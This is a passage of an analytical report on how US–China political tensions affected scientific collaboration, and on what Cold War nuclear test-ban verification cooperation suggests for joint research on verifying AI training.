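The main evidence for a political break is timing. ASPI analysed more than seven million papers on 74 critical technologies from 2005 to 2024 and found that US–China collaboration grew for most of that period, peaked in 2019 and then fell. US scientists were involved in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016, but only slightly more than a quarter in the latest data. ASPI concludes that policies adopted since the late 2010s, such as the China Initiative, are having an effect.

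Growth in China's domestic research can't explain either finding. The first is a fall in the amount of joint work (weighted by the number of authors), not in its share of a growing total. The second compares the United States only with China's other foreign partners, so papers written entirely within China don't affect it. But the pandemic began within months of the peak, and China's growing ties with other countries would have reduced the US share even if American scientists had changed nothing.

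Wagner and Cai used Europe as a comparison to try to separate the effects of politics from those of the pandemic. US–China papers fell from 2.71% of the world's papers in 2019 to 2.36% in 2021. Between 2016 and 2021, the share of China's papers with a US coauthor fell from 12% to 8%, while the share with a coauthor in the European Union (including Britain) did not fall. The pandemic closed borders to Europeans too, and growth in China's domestic papers should have diluted both shares. The share of US papers with a Chinese coauthor also began to fall around 2019. Wagner and Cai concluded that political tension mattered more than the pandemic.

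This is good evidence that something specific to the United States and China changed. It does not show which policy or government was responsible, because US visa restrictions, criminal investigations and Chinese caution would all look the same in the data. Marina Zhang, who studies Chinese innovation at the University of Technology Sydney, told Scientific American that political tensions were contributing to the decline and that the pandemic had made it worse.

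Four years later, one of the same two researchers put much more weight on China's growth. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, used Scopus, another commercial index, to follow China's papers from 2018 to 2025. Total output rose from about 604,000 papers a year to 1.31 million, and papers with only domestic authors rose from 464,000 to 1.08 million. By subtraction, papers with a foreign coauthor increased from about 140,000 to 230,000. That is growth of 64%, compared with 133% for purely domestic papers. (Wagner gives the growth in total output as 54%, but the counts imply that it more than doubled.)

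On these numbers, Chinese scientists were writing more papers with foreign co-authors than ever, but such papers fell from 23% to 18% of their output. *Growth of global science* (2026) also finds that papers shared between organisations within China have grown by 19% a year, faster than the country's total output. A Chinese scientist who needs a partner with particular equipment or skills can now more often find one in China.

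Wagner then compared fields and found that the international share fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, engineering, physics and materials science, but by 8 to 24 points in subjects of little security concern, such as psychology, nursing and dentistry. If security policy were driving the decline, fields with military uses should have had the largest falls. Wagner's explanation is that restrictions make all collaboration harder, and that scientists give up the partnerships they value least and keep those at the forefront of their field.

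The main weakness of this comparison is that it combines all of China's foreign partners. If a computer scientist in Shanghai replaced a colleague in Boston with one in Singapore, China's international share would stay the same. The 2026 results are therefore compatible with the fall in US–China papers that Wagner and Cai found. They show that China's computer scientists did not withdraw from international work, but can't show whether they kept their American partners.

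The fields also differ in ways unrelated to security. The pandemic may have affected clinical research more than programming, and Wagner notes that Chinese policy encouraged domestic research in health. Comparing fields could therefore miss a strong effect of security policy on computer science if something else had an even stronger effect on nursing.

Wagner also looked for changes in how computer scientists described their work in about 9,000 papers with a Chinese address. Between 2014–2017 and 2019–2023, the word "cryptography" became 63% less frequent in the papers' titles and abstracts, compared with 6% less in computer science worldwide. "Authentication" fell by 72%, compared with 14% worldwide. Wagner interprets this as researchers choosing less sensitive language.

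That interpretation is doubtful, because other military-sounding words became much more common in the same papers. Mentions of drones rose by 629%, far more than elsewhere. Many of the papers also probably had no foreign coauthor, so the researchers had less reason to worry about alarming an American funder. But if some researchers do avoid these words, a keyword search would miss part of the work on verification, which relies on both cryptography and authentication.

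China's growth probably explains most of the fall in the overall share of its papers with foreign co-authors. It does not explain why the United States came to make up a smaller share of China's foreign partners, or why joint work in critical technologies declined after 2019. Politics is a likely cause of those changes, though national totals can't prove it. Studies comparing scientists more and less exposed to the policies can test this better.

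### How other countries' ties moved

China has close political relations with some of its new partners. Pakistan did almost no joint research with China in 2005 but was its seventh most intensive partner in critical technologies by 2019, ahead of Japan, according to ASPI. Saudi Arabia rose from 46th place to eighth between 2005 and 2024. Italy's ties with China also deepened. ASPI links this to the lack of research money in Italy after the European debt crisis.

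Britain's collaboration with China levelled off from 2021 but did not clearly fall, even though grants from Britain's national research funder for joint projects dropped from £112 million in 2016 to £400,000 in 2022. Some papers from older grants would still have been appearing, and many joint papers never depended on such grants. A funding ban may therefore reduce joint papers much less than it reduces funding, at least for the first few years.

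Gallo and colleagues found that, in AI research, Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China between 2000 and 2021. France, Italy, Canada, Japan, Israel and the Netherlands moved closer to both. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan moved closer to China and away from the United States.

Raw counts can give a different impression. *Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010-2024* (2026) found that China had recently overtaken the United States as the main partner of 14 EU countries in two-country papers on computer science and engineering. Both results can be true of a country like Germany, because its papers with China can multiply and still be fewer than expected given how much international research China now takes part in.

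Singapore's position matters most for the example project. Its joint AI papers with China increased by about 120% from 2016 to 2021, while those with the United States seem to have levelled off around 2020, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Singapore's AI research collaboration with China more than doubled*. A Singaporean university is therefore likely to have worked with Chinese colleagues. But the US partner might ask whether a verifier with so many ties to China is neutral, although joint papers are weak evidence of bias.

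### What the counts leave out

None of these sources has a complete count of US–China AI papers for 2025 or 2026. ASPI's figures end in 2024, and the conference papers stop in the middle of that year. Wagner's figures continue to 2025 but do not separate the United States from other partners. The Pentagon's matrix of March 2026 and the collaborations that ended after its audits will not show up clearly in publication data for another year or two, so it is too early to say from such data whether this year's rules have had any effect.

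The data also exclude unpublished research. AI companies keep much of their research secret, and governments classify some of theirs. If the three universities in the example project agreed on a test but published their results separately, a coauthorship count would miss their cooperation. It would also miss a partnership that a compliance office stopped at the first meeting. Wagner therefore regards the effect of policy seen in published papers as a minimum.

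No available dataset counts joint papers on verification. The Emerging Technology Observatory tracks eight fields, including AI safety, cybersecurity and chip design, but not verification. Verification papers could fall under any of those three fields, or under none. The Observatory also leaves out any pair of countries with fewer than 25 joint papers in a year, because small numbers are unreliable. Even if it added a category for verification, the data would therefore omit US-Chinese collaboration that produced two papers a month.

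The field is small enough that someone could count its joint papers by hand, by listing the main papers and checking where their authors work. The list would include the study by Bucknall and colleagues, which recommends verification as a subject on which rivals could cooperate. None of its 22 authors lists an institution in China.

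## How investigations and visa rules changed scientists' behaviour

Several studies have tried to isolate the effect of US policy by following individual scientists in the US and China and comparing those who had ties to the other country with similar colleagues who did not. Most focus on 2018, when US prosecutors and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began investigating scientists over undisclosed links to China.

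### The China Initiative and the NIH inquiries

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. It prosecuted at least 150 defendants in 77 cases, according to a count by MIT Technology Review cited in The Daily Northwestern (2025). About three quarters of the cases had not led to a conviction by December 2021, although some were still pending.

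Few of the defendants were academics. The Wire China counts about 20 indicted US-based academics. Only one was charged with stealing secrets, and three years into the programme, four had pleaded guilty or been convicted. A slightly broader tally in APA Justice's *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report* lists 24 academics and government scientists, nine of whom had been acquitted or had their cases dismissed. Prosecutors typically accused them of hiding a Chinese post or Chinese income from a US funder.

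Several prominent cases collapsed. In July 2021 the Justice Department dropped all charges against Qing Wang, a Cleveland Clinic researcher with a $3.6 million NIH grant, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ's “China Initiative” Falters* (2021). In January 2022 it dropped its case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineering professor, because prosecutors concluded they could not sustain the charges, as Will Thomas of AIP reported. By then Chen's laboratory had closed and his research group had dispersed. Prosecutors won some cases, including one against the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber. A jury convicted him of lying to the FBI about his ties to China and failing to report Chinese income on his tax returns, according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022).

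Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's National Security Division, ended the programme on 23 February 2022. He said it was "not the right approach" (Kwok, 2022, *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative but Remains Focused on China-Related Enforcement*). He also said that grouping the cases under one name had contributed to a "harmful perception" that the department used a lower standard for conduct related to China (WorldECR, 2022). But he stood by the pending cases (WFDD, 2022).

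Republican senators objected to the decision. In a letter to Olsen, Grassley (2022) pointed out that 80% of the department's economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. This is a good reason to investigate Chinese espionage, but a weaker reason to prosecute academics over disclosure forms, since almost none of the academic cases alleged theft.

The NIH inquiries were less public but reached many more academics. On 20 August 2018 the agency's director wrote to US universities about foreign influence and undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists at at least 93 institutions, and 90% concerned resources or activities in China. Some scientists lost their grants or jobs, and a few faced criminal investigation. In 2024 Monica Bertagnolli, then the NIH director, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult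 climate" for Asian researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*, a column on health research.

### Visa limits since 2018

In 2018 the State Department shortened the visas of Chinese graduate students in some sensitive technical fields. President Trump signed a stricter rule, Proclamation 10043, in May 2020. It bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on student or exchange visas if they have studied at, worked for or received funding from an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which aims to put civilian technology to military use. Undergraduates are exempt. The proclamation has no end date, and the Biden administration kept it.

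The government did not publish a list of these organisations with the proclamation. In the example project, a doctoral student from the Chinese university might therefore find out only from a visa refusal that the university counts as one. The student could still work on the project from China, but could not spend a term in the US laboratory learning how its recording software works.

The proclamation came in the first months of the pandemic, so it is difficult to measure how much it reduced travel. Wagner and Cai report that in 2020 visas for Chinese students fell to 10% of their earlier level.

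In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. That August, President Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, which made the policy hard for applicants to predict. The broader travel bans that took effect in June 2025 and January 2026 do not include China. These measures are too recent for the studies below to cover their effects.

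### How the studies compare scientists

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, used difference-in-differences to compare US life scientists who had published with colleagues in China to those whose foreign coauthors all worked elsewhere. They attributed the difference in how much the two groups changed after 2018 to the investigations.

For the average scientist with Chinese coauthors, papers published before 2019 collected about 384 citations per publication year, and later papers collected 147. In the comparison group, the figure fell from 114 to 48. Both groups declined because recent papers have had less time to collect citations. But the figure for scientists with Chinese coauthors fell to 38% of its earlier level, compared with 42% for the comparison group, which gives an estimated relative loss of about 9%. After adjusting for the scientists'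 earlier output and ethnicity, Jia and colleagues put the loss at 10.5%.

The method assumes that the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the investigations. Researchers can test this by checking whether the groups changed at similar rates in earlier years, although this does not guarantee that they would have continued to do so.

Three other studies use the same method. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025), which updates a paper first circulated in 2023, examines researchers in China. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) examines students and scientists with Chinese names. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines how US scientists changed their research topics.

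| Study | Exposed group | Comparison group | Years | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 US life scientists with coauthors in China | 78,086 with coauthors only in other foreign countries | 2015–2021 | 2% fewer biomedical papers, 10% fewer citations to them |
| Aghion and colleagues | 23,662 researchers in China who relied on US coauthors | 17,858 who relied on European coauthors | 2013–2021 | 6% fewer citations, 9% fewer papers in top journals |
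| Flynn and colleagues, scientists | 45,177 US-based scientists with Chinese names | 228,139 US-based scientists with other names | 2013–2019 | 8% fewer papers |
| Flynn and colleagues, students | Doctoral students with Chinese names | Other doctoral students (129,223 in both groups together) | 2008–2019 | 15% less likely to enrol in the United States |
| Li and colleagues | 6,926 US scientists with at least three papers with Chinese colleagues | 13,685 similar scientists with other foreign coauthors | Before and after 2019 | 17.5% less federal funding a year |

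### US scientists with Chinese coauthors

Even if the sample studied by Jia and colleagues included all 214 scientists in the known NIH cases, they would make up only 0.6% of its life scientists with Chinese coauthors. A decline across the whole group must therefore come largely from people whom nobody investigated. Jia and colleagues also found that scientists at universities with publicly known cases did no worse than those elsewhere.

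The decline began in 2019, a year before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money or had more joint work with China. This pattern is consistent with the investigations having contributed to it. Papers with Chinese coauthors became less common, and additional work with other countries did not make up for the loss.

Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists. The NIH had suspended funding for two of them, and one had almost closed a laboratory as a result. Others felt they had to choose between federal money and their Chinese partners. They knew they could legally have both, but feared that any mistake in their reports would bring intense scrutiny.

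The main weakness of Jia and colleagues' study is that it found a large effect on citations but a very small one on the number of papers, and they can't tell whether the papers got worse or other scientists became less willing to cite them. Flynn and colleagues found that research teams in China began citing US work less after 2016. US scientists with Chinese partners probably had more readers in China, so some of the decline in their citations may have come from those readers citing US work less.

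Li and colleagues studied funding across all of science and engineering. US scientists with Chinese coauthors lost federal funding relative to their peers, and more of them stopped publishing. By the end of 2021, 92% were still active, compared with 95% of the comparison group. The departures were concentrated in fields such as engineering and computing. Grant data can't show whether these scientists applied less often or were rejected more often.

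Many scientists also changed topic, which Li and colleagues measured by comparing the journals cited in a scientist's new papers with those cited in earlier ones. Among scientists who kept their old topics, those with Chinese ties lost significantly more federal funding than the others, but among those who changed topic the difference was not significant. The change of topic may not explain this, because scientists chose whether to change, and those with better prospects of new funding may have been more likely to do so. In the fields with the highest rates of departure, including nanotechnology and digital hardware, changing topic was associated with larger funding losses.

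### Researchers in China

Aghion and colleagues chose two groups of researchers so that general changes in Chinese science would affect both. Between 2008 and 2012, the exposed group had relied heavily on US coauthors and had none in Europe, while the comparison group had relied heavily on European coauthors and had none in the US. After 2018, the exposed group's papers with US coauthors fell by about 7% relative to the comparison group's papers with European coauthors. For papers in top journals, the fall was about 14%.

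These researchers became 7% less likely to publish with a new or short-term US coauthor, but worked slightly more often with long-term US coauthors. They turned to people from China and other countries instead, so they gained new coauthors as often as before. But the replacements had weaker publication records on average, and the researchers' own work was cited less.

Aghion and colleagues estimate that Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 without the restrictions, instead of 60,000. This is a rough extrapolation from an atypical sample, which leaves out anyone who worked with both Americans and Europeans, including many of China's strongest scientists. Those scientists might have found it easier to replace an American partner, or they might have lost more.

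The study also can't separate the effects of the China Initiative from those of the NIH inquiries or the other restrictions of 2018, because they all began within months of each other. Aghion and colleagues treat them as one shock. The last two years of data fall in the pandemic, which would bias the result if it disrupted Chinese collaboration with the United States more than with Europe.

### Effects before the formal rules

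Flynn and colleagues exclude the pandemic's effects by ending their data in 2019. They found that students with Chinese names became less likely to start a doctorate in the United States from 2016, two years before the China Initiative and the new visa limits. Many went to universities in other English-speaking countries instead. The decline was larger among graduates of top universities, who presumably had the most alternatives. Flynn and colleagues estimate that 5,760 fewer Chinese students started a US doctorate between 2016 and 2019 than otherwise would have. Those who graduated in the United States also became 4% less likely to take their first job there.

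Visa refusals probably don't explain this. Flynn and colleagues cite earlier research that found no increase in refusals of student visas to Chinese applicants in these years. In their application data from two universities, Chinese applications fell sharply at the one in a Republican-leaning state but not at the one in a Democratic-leaning state, which suggests that some students were put off before applying. Two universities are too few to establish a national pattern, although the enrolment data show a similar difference between states.

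US-based scientists with Chinese names published about 8% fewer papers than their peers and were 10% more likely to stop publishing. The decline was about the same for scientists with no Chinese coauthors, grants or former addresses. Flynn and colleagues interpret this as fear among people who felt suspected because of their ethnicity. But if scrutiny of Chinese ties were the main cause, the decline should have been larger among scientists who had such ties. Other causes may therefore also have contributed, such as a shortage of graduate students, which Flynn and colleagues suggest made the decline worse.

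The study relies on software that guesses ethnicity from names, and its student data come from people who chose to post their CVs online. Because it treats 2016 as the turning point, it measures the effect of the whole deterioration in relations, including hostile campaign speeches, and can't isolate the effect of any single policy.

Flynn and colleagues found no significant fall in output among scientists in China, even those who had relied heavily on US research. This is compatible with the losses that Aghion and colleagues found. Flynn and colleagues selected people who cited American papers, and anyone can still read and cite a published paper. Losing a coauthor may reduce a researcher's output more. Aghion and colleagues' data also cover two more years.

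### Fear and federal grants

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers of Chinese origin at US universities, which drew 1,304 responses between December 2021 and March 2022. Of the respondents, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65% worried about collaborating with China and 61% had thought about leaving the US. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more.

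Engineers and computer scientists were much more likely than other respondents to consider avoiding federal grants. The difference disappeared once Xie and colleagues accounted for respondents' fear of doing research. Greater fear seems to explain the difference, though a survey taken at one point in time can't prove that fear led them to consider avoiding grants.

Of 445 respondents who wanted to avoid grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures, and 66% worried that working with Chinese colleagues would put them under suspicion.

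These percentages are probably too high for Chinese-origin scientists as a whole. Xie and colleagues surveyed a non-random sample for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's arrest. They warn that frightened people may have been more likely to answer and that respondents may have exaggerated. The answers also describe intentions, and the number of scientists who actually returned to China, though rising, remained very small compared with the number who stayed.

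Aghion and colleagues cite a separate 2021 poll of 1,949 researchers at leading US universities. Of those who had recently done research involving China, 16% had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly. The most common reason was a wish to keep their distance because of the China Initiative. The poll suggests that most existing collaborations survived, at least until 2021.

Scientists who still apply with a Chinese partner may also face more sceptical reviewers. In *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave US policymakers and scientists research proposals that were identical except that a key collaborator worked in either China or Germany. Both groups were less willing to support the proposals with a collaborator in China, and more likely to attach conditions when they did. Only the country differed,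 so this is strong evidence that a partner's location affects people's judgement. However, this was an experiment, and a real panel would know more about the partner and the subject.

### Easier travel to China

*How Visa-Free Policies Fuel International Research Collaboration* (Cai, Liu and Wang, 2025) tested whether joint research increased when China began letting citizens of some countries visit without a visa. It compared 15 countries that gained visa-free entry between December 2023 and July 2024 with 66 that did not, counting their joint papers with China on arXiv, the preprint site where much AI research appears. Between July 2023 and November 2024, joint papers with the 15 countries rose by roughly 14% relative to the others.

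Some of the increase appeared a month after the change, although most research takes far longer. Visitors may have helped finish projects already under way, or some of the effect may be chance. The estimated increase was smaller and not statistically significant for countries with strong research systems, which are most like the United States.

By June 2025 China had extended the policy to 47 countries, but not to the United States. The policy also applies to travel into China, while Proclamation 10043 blocks travel in the other direction. The study is therefore some evidence that meeting in person helps, but a poor guide to what would happen if the United States relaxed its visa rules.

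### The break with Russian science

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, many Western governments and research organisations formally suspended cooperation with Russian institutions. In *Frontlines and faultlines*, Ding (2026) followed about 1.5 million publications linked to Russian institutions and 273,000 linked to Ukrainian ones from 2000 to 2023. Russia's research ties with the West and Ukraine weakened, while its work with other neighbouring countries grew. Ukrainian scientists worked more with the West.

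Russia fell from first to ninth place among the foreign partners of Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences after the invasion, according to research that Ding cites. By contrast, ASPI notes that the United States was still China's largest research partner after five years of decline. The shift in Russia's partners resembles what happened in China, where researchers who lost American coauthors found others.

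The comparison is limited because Ding's data end in 2023 and so include many papers that scientists had started before the invasion. The war also destroyed laboratories and displaced scientists, which would have reduced Ukraine's joint work even without sanctions or boycotts. Still, the Russian case shows that a formal break can reduce joint work more than the suspicion and selective investigations that US and Chinese scientists experienced before 2022. US funders have since adopted or proposed bans on collaboration that are a step towards such a break, though they do not cover all research with China.

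### Inferences for AI safety

None of these studies examines AI safety separately, and their percentages don't carry over to the field, because the largest samples come from other fields and AI safety depends more on private money than medical research does. The evidence on computer science is also mixed. The survey found more fear of applying for federal grants in computer science than in most fields, but Wagner's later comparison of Chinese papers found that the international share fell less in computer science than in nursing or dentistry.

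The loss of new partnerships is more relevant to verification, because joint work on it has barely begun and would depend almost entirely on them. Several scientists told Jia and colleagues that they were less willing to start projects with China. Long-standing collaborations in fields such as computer vision may well continue, but researchers who don't already know each other may never start comparing training records.

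Having to replace a partner also harms verification research more than it harms a field like chemistry. A Chinese chemist who loses an American coauthor can look for another in Germany and still do good chemistry. If the Chinese university in the example project replaced its American partner with a German one, the software might work just as well, but the US government would have less reason to trust it because no American would have helped build or test it.

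Research on devices in and around chips is probably the most exposed, because digital hardware is among the fields where US scientists with Chinese ties lost the most funding, and changing topic did not help. Checking training records is closer to ordinary machine learning, but it still involves unpublished code and a Chinese partner, which may be enough to worry a professor who remembers the Chen case.

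Fear of paperwork is easier to reduce than political tension. The US university could have its lawyers review the example project, complete the disclosure forms centrally and confirm in writing that the professor may take part. This would address the most common reason scientists in the survey gave for avoiding grants. It would not help if the rules changed during the project, and it would do little for a Chinese student who has already decided to study in Canada.

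## Joint research on nuclear verification

American scientists worked on nuclear verification with Soviet, Russian and Chinese colleagues from the 1970s to the 2000s, despite export controls and fear of espionage. Some of their work became part of treaties, and one programme ended in a spy scandal. Bucknall and colleagues open their study of cooperation on AI safety with one of these projects, the US–Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988.

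### A network that rivals designed

An underground nuclear explosion sends waves through the Earth that instruments on other continents can record. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could pool these recordings to monitor a future ban on nuclear tests. Governments on both sides of the Cold War appointed the members, who were responsible for designing the monitoring network, while diplomats were responsible for the treaty.

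The group ran three large trials. In the first, in 1984, countries exchanged only summary measurements of seismic waves. In the second, in 1991, they exchanged full recordings. Each country kept the right to judge for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 built on the group's design for its seismic network. The treaty has never entered into force, but the network is running and has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The design took 20 years, and it is the best example of rivals jointly designing a verification system that is still in use.

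Cooperation between the two superpowers alone was more fragile. As van der Vink and Paine recount in *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the United States proposed in 1979 to put an American seismic station in Obninsk, near Moscow. The Soviet government accepted a few months later. By then its army had gone into Afghanistan, and the United States had responded with controls on technology transfer that prevented it from supplying the equipment and so from gathering the data it wanted about Soviet tests.

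### The private agreement of 1986

The next attempt came from outside government. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. The group's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) gives the purpose as showing that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. The Soviet Union had stopped testing the year before and wanted the United States to do the same.

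The Central Committee of the ruling Soviet Communist Party endorsed the project on 9 July 1986 (*CPSU CC Resolution*, 1986). The resolution put the Academy's vice president, Yevgeny Velikhov, in charge and required all foreign specialists to come through the Academy. It also told the party's propaganda department to promote the project, so the Soviet leadership clearly saw a political use for it. An American team set up the first station in Kazakhstan on the same day, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, by Berger, Brune and colleagues. Six of that paper's 16 authors were Soviet.

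The US government was sceptical of the agreement but did not openly oppose it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists*. It did put a condition on the American half of the project. Soviet seismologists could visit the proposed sites around the Nevada test site only if they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of the US government's preferred measuring method. The Soviet side said that this was the wrong delegation for that. The seismologists did not see the sites on that trip, so the Americans had to choose them alone.

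The partners shared their seismic recordings, but the Soviet government still did not disclose the yields of its nuclear tests (the energy they released). In September 1987 the scientists set off three large chemical explosions near the Soviet test site to check how sensitive the stations were. Chemical explosions reveal no weapons secrets, so they served the same purpose as the toy model in the example project.

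The first year cost the environmental group about $2.4 million. In April 1988 a consortium of US universities and the US Geological Survey took over the American side with government money. Cochran (1990), in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*, told a Senate committee that four stations were sending data to the United States. Running the whole network for a year cost a fraction as much as one on-site measurement by the government's preferred method. Cochran had conceived the project and was not neutral, but Congress later funded work that private donors had started. A foundation that funds AI verification research today could reasonably hope that government funding will follow.

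### Two ways to measure an explosion

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States did not ratify it for 16 years, officially because nobody could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. The Soviet government preferred to measure them with seismic waves, while the Reagan administration preferred to use a cable in the ground.

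The seismic method has two steps. Stations around the world first measure the size of the waves, which gives a magnitude *M*. Analysts then convert the magnitude into a yield *q*, in kilotons, using a formula fitted to past explosions of known size:

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction

The constants *A* and *B* came mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. Kazakhstan sits on cooler rock, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal there. Without a correction, the Nevada formula can greatly overestimate yields elsewhere. It gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton bomb that the United States exploded in Alaska in 1965.

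In 1977 the scientific panel that advised the US Air Force on monitoring accepted that estimates of the size of Soviet tests needed a correction, but it chose one only about half as large as the data suggested because it did not want to underestimate any test. As a result, legal tests close to the 150-kiloton limit looked like violations, and between 1981 and 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" cheating. But *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by Congress's technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment, concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

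The partners in the example project face almost the same problem because US and Chinese chips round numbers differently. A wrong correction that seemed cautious led to false accusations against the Soviet Union for most of a decade. If American verifiers had to guess how Chinese chips round, they could easily make the same mistake.

Yield estimates also had random error, which officials in the 1970s put at a "factor of two", meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A country could not have relied on this error to hide a violation, because a 300-kiloton test had only about a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less, and the error could just as easily make a violation look larger. Pentagon witnesses nonetheless told Congress that, because of this error, the Soviet Union might be testing at 300 kilotons undetected.

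Analysts can reduce random error by combining different types of seismic wave. If *n* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor *K*, the combined factor is

*F* = *K*<sup>1/√*n*</sup>

Combining three methods of estimating yield, each uncertain by a factor of two, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5. It does not remove the bias, which affects every measurement in the same direction. To remove that, scientists need a few explosions of known yield at the same site.

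In the American method, called CORRTEX, engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments record how fast it shortens. The speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock give the yield. Near the 150-kiloton limit, a one-metre error in the distance between the bomb and the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

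The Reagan administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismic methods could do about as well once scientists had calibrated them for the Soviet site. CORRTEX also can't detect a secret test, because it only works if the tester lets the other side dig a hole beside the bomb.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in December 1987 to try the methods on each other's nuclear tests. Until then the Soviet government had objected that CORRTEX would bring American spies too close to its bombs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. Specialists from the weapons laboratories worked out the details with diplomats in Geneva, and the foreign ministers signed the final agreement in Moscow in May 1988. The James Martin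 Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes the experiment as the first chance for scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories to work together.

The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the second at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. CORRTEX, the method the United States preferred, put the Nevada yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, according to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite. The Soviet seismic estimate was 140 kilotons, within the limit. American officials insisted that the test had complied, and they may well have been right, since a method with a 30% error will sometimes overestimate the yield.

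The treaty's negotiators had expected this kind of trouble and allowed each side one or two slight, accidental breaches a year. An AI agreement would need a similar allowance for false alarms.

After the second explosion, the White House said that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and not intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). One explosion at each site could not show which method was more accurate. The US government also kept secret the results and the yields of five past tests that each side had disclosed to the other, so outside scientists could not check the official conclusions. Cochran complained that it withheld them even though the Soviet government did not object to publication.

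The experiment settled the political dispute. The new protocol to the treaty allowed either side to use either method, or both, on any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and it entered into force that December.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the experiment. Relations had improved greatly since Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, which made both the experiment and the treaty easier. Van der Vink and Paine argue that accuracy had never been the real issue, and that officials who wanted to keep testing used it to put off a complete ban. This view is unsurprising from Paine, who worked for the group behind the private stations. But Frank Gaffney, a Pentagon official of the time, wrote soon after leaving office that "the more time wasted" on such experiments, the easier it would be to resist a full ban. Governments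 can also use joint research to postpone an agreement, and one might fund AI verification for that reason.

### Equipment that neither side controls

The protocol's rules for equipment may be the most useful part of this history for AI. A CORRTEX cable runs from beside a secret bomb to the other side's recorder, much as a network tap would run from a rival's chips to a verifier's computer. In both cases the host has to make sure the cable carries only what the agreement allows.

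The protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) provides for an "anti-intrusiveness device" in each cable, which cuts off any signal unrelated to the explosion's yield. The host supplies the device, from types that both sides have approved, and the verifiers install it while the host watches. Either side may test it, but neither may touch it unless the other is present. Shortly before the explosion, everyone leaves and the host takes control of the switch.

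Similar rules cover the rest of the equipment, so neither side has to trust the other. When the verifiers leave their recording station, both sides seal it. The verifiers give the host a diagram of their instruments, which the host can reject. The host also receives a copy of the measurements and enough of the verifiers' software to read the data. If the verifiers want a photograph, someone from the host country takes it, and the verifiers decide whether it is good enough.

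### The US–Russian laboratories

The people who met during the experiment kept in touch. Soon after the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, the directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited one another. American officials feared that nuclear material would go missing and that unpaid Russian weapons scientists would take jobs abroad, so they let the laboratories deal with each other directly.

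The scientists started with basic physics they could publish, such as experiments with very strong magnetic fields. From 1994 they also worked on protecting and accounting for plutonium and uranium. A separate agreement between the two governments, which lasted until 2005, covered unclassified research on warhead safety and on ways to monitor dismantlement. Weapon designs stayed secret throughout the collaboration.

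The exchanges improved security at Russian nuclear sites and gave each side technical contacts it could call. Evgeny Avrorin, a participant and the scientific director of one of the Russian laboratories, recalled that the most important result of the 1988 experiment was the trust people built step by step. Despite this trust, Russia ended most of the cooperation after relations collapsed in 2014.

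The Russian case is unusual because the Russian side was short of money. The United States paid for much of the work, which gave Russian laboratories a strong reason to give access. China's AI laboratories don't need American money, so a joint project would have to offer them something else.

### The US–Chinese laboratories and the Cox Report

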